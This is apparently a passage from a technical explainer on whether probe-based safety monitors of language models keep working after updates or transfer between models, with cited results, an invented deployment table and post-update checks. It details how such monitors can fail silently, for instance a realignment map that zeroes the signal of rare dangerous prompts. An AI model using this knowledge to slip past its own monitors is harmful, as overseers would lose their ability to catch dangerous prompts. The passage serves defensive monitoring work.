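Duan set a gain of 0.05 as the threshold for success before running the tests. The predictor reached it in three of the four tests but gained only 0.026 in the fourth, which used a model it had not learned from. The benchmark has two models, so the predictor had only one to learn from in that test.

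Such predictions can help a developer decide what to test first. In Duan's test, rechecking the 30% of cases with the highest predicted risk caught as many as 38 percentage points more of the large drops than the comparison methods did. But with a correlation of about 0.7, many individual predictions will be off, so a low predicted risk doesn't justify leaving a monitor untested.

### Carrying probes between different models

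A learned map can also connect models that share no weights, though usually with some drop in accuracy. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) trained linear maps with offsets between small and larger models of the same family. In model stitching, one model starts a computation and another finishes it, with such a map connecting the two. Starting in Gemma-2-2B and finishing in Gemma-2-9B raised the next-token prediction loss by 39% compared with the larger model alone, so the map loses a good deal of information.

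A probe needs much less of that information. Chen, Merullo and colleagues mapped the activations of Pythia-160M into the space of Pythia-70M and applied the smaller model's probes unchanged. Averaged over eight classification tasks, the transferred probes were about as accurate as probes trained on the larger model. That average could hide failures on individual tasks. When the same team transferred directions that make a model reply in a given language, the directions worked well for some languages and poorly for others.

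Transfer between model families seems to lose more. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) used 12,800 neutral texts to fit ridge maps between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Truthfulness and sentiment probes transferred with these maps kept 81% to 91% of the target model's above-chance AUROC, but only 65% to 79% of the distance between the two classes, measured in standard deviations.

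The second measure is more relevant to an alarm that must keep false positives rare. If scores in each class follow normal distributions with equal spread, a probe with an AUROC of 0.97 catches 63% of positives at a 1% false-positive rate. A transferred probe that keeps 70% of the separation between the classes has an AUROC of 0.91 but catches only 32% at the same false-positive rate.

Bakker and Louizos transfer probes without fitting a map between models. They describe each activation by its angles to the activations of a few hundred shared reference inputs, called anchors, so a probe can use the same list of angles in any model. In their main safety tests, transferred probes had AUROCs of 0.864 and 0.836 on two datasets, compared with 0.949 and 0.875 for probes trained on the target model. Recall fell further than AUROC. In a related test, AUROC fell from 0.998 to 0.890, and recall at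 a 10% false-positive rate fell from 99.5% to 76.0%.

Transfer can also fail when the target model represents the property clearly. A probe that predicted whether a mathematical solution would be correct had an AUROC of only 0.524 when Bakker and Louizos transferred it to GPT-OSS-20B. A new probe trained on that model reached 0.787.

Anchors may also help with ordinary fine-tuning, though combining layers probably matters more. After Qwen2.5-7B was trained on refusals, standard probes lost 0.048 to 0.081 in AUROC. Anchored probes that combined six layers lost at most 0.012, but those that read a single layer lost 0.065 to 0.130.

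### What realignment assumes

Realignment can restore a probe only if the new model still represents the property at the chosen layer and the property still means the same thing. Shire and Kim excluded successive versions of the safety classifier Llama Guard from their main comparison because its categories of harm had changed. A realignment map could recover the old categories but not add the new ones.

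The inputs used to fit the map must also include ones like those the monitor is meant to catch. Suppose that ordinary prompts vary only in the first of two coordinates and have 0 in the second, while a rare kind of dangerous prompt has 2 in the second. The probe reads only the second coordinate and raises an alarm at 1. An update then reverses that coordinate's sign. A ridge map fitted to ordinary prompts preserves the first coordinate but sets the second to 0, because it was always 0 in the fitting data. The map reproduces ordinary activations almost perfectly, but a dangerous prompt now scores 0 instead of 2 and raises no alarm.

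Fitting the map to real traffic hardly helps if dangerous prompts are rare. If one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous, a sample of 10,000 contains about one. Developers often judge a map by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the old activations that it reproduces. If the map got that one prompt completely wrong, $R^2$ would typically fall by only about 0.0001. Adding stored dangerous prompts to the sample requires no new labels, but it helps only with kinds of danger the developer already knows about.

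Sadeghi and Becker found that their maps fit worse on other inputs, with an $R^2$ of 0.48 to 0.70 on neutral text but only 0.13 to 0.47 on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. The transferred probes still worked fairly well, because a probe needs only one direction and $R^2$ averages over all of them. The overall fit is therefore not a reliable guide to whether a particular probe will work after transfer.

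### An invented deployment example

The figures in this example are invented, but the changes are about as large as some that Duan and Shire and Kim measured. A service receives a million prompts a day, 100 of them harmful. Before an update, its probe catches 70% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Situation | False-positive rate | Recall | Harmful prompts missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
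| Before the update | 1% | 70% | 30 | 9,999 |
| Signal weakens, developer resets threshold | 1% | 58% | 42 | 9,999 |
| Scores fall, old threshold | 0.05% | 35% | 65 | 500 |
| Scores rise, old threshold | 10% | 90% | 10 | 99,990 |

When scores rise, recall improves, but the alarms may overwhelm the people or systems that review them. If reviewers can check 10,000 alarms a day and choose them at random, they see only about nine of the 90 harmful prompts that the probe caught. Reviewing the 10,000 alarms with the highest scores would be better, and it amounts to raising the threshold.

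When scores fall, alarms drop from about 10,000 to about 500 a day. A developer might mistake this for an improvement, although the monitor now misses more than twice as many harmful prompts.

A weaker signal is the hardest problem to notice. After the developer resets the threshold, the daily total of alarms falls only from 10,069 to 10,057, but the probe misses 12 more harmful prompts every day. The developer would detect this loss only by testing the probe on examples already labeled as harmful.

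### Checks after an update

Developers should measure a monitor's false-positive rate and recall at the threshold they use. Measuring the false-positive rate requires only stored harmless prompts. Shire and Kim compared ways to detect cases where this rate had at least doubled or halved. Counting alarms on stored prompts identified 94% of these cases, while a rule based on AUROC identified 2%. Counting also raised a warning in 11% of the cases without such a change, partly because samples are small. At a 1% rate, 1,000 harmless prompts produce about ten alarms, give or take three.

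Measuring recall requires labelled harmful prompts. If true recall is 70%, an estimate from 100 prompts has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, and one from 400 prompts has a standard error of 2.3. A test with only 100 prompts could easily miss the 12-point drop in the example above.

Running the same prompts through both versions also shows whether the probe classifies each one the same way. Suppose the probe catches 280 of 400 harmful prompts with each version, but with the new one it misses 60 that it caught before and catches 60 that it previously missed. Recall is still 70%, but the 60 new misses might all involve the same kind of attack.

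Using several random seeds helps separate a typical result from a lucky one. After one of Shire and Kim's fine-tunes, one of five probes lost 0.055 in AUROC, although the average loss stayed below 0.05. Developers who train their own models can also repeat the fine-tune with different seeds to get a better idea of what the next update might do. They still need to test the exact model and probe they plan to deploy.

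Finally, developers need new labelled cases, because old test prompts may not resemble current threats. Tsatsos set thresholds that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest. On toxic prompts from another benchmark, the same probes and thresholds caught only 19% to 34%, even though the models had not changed.
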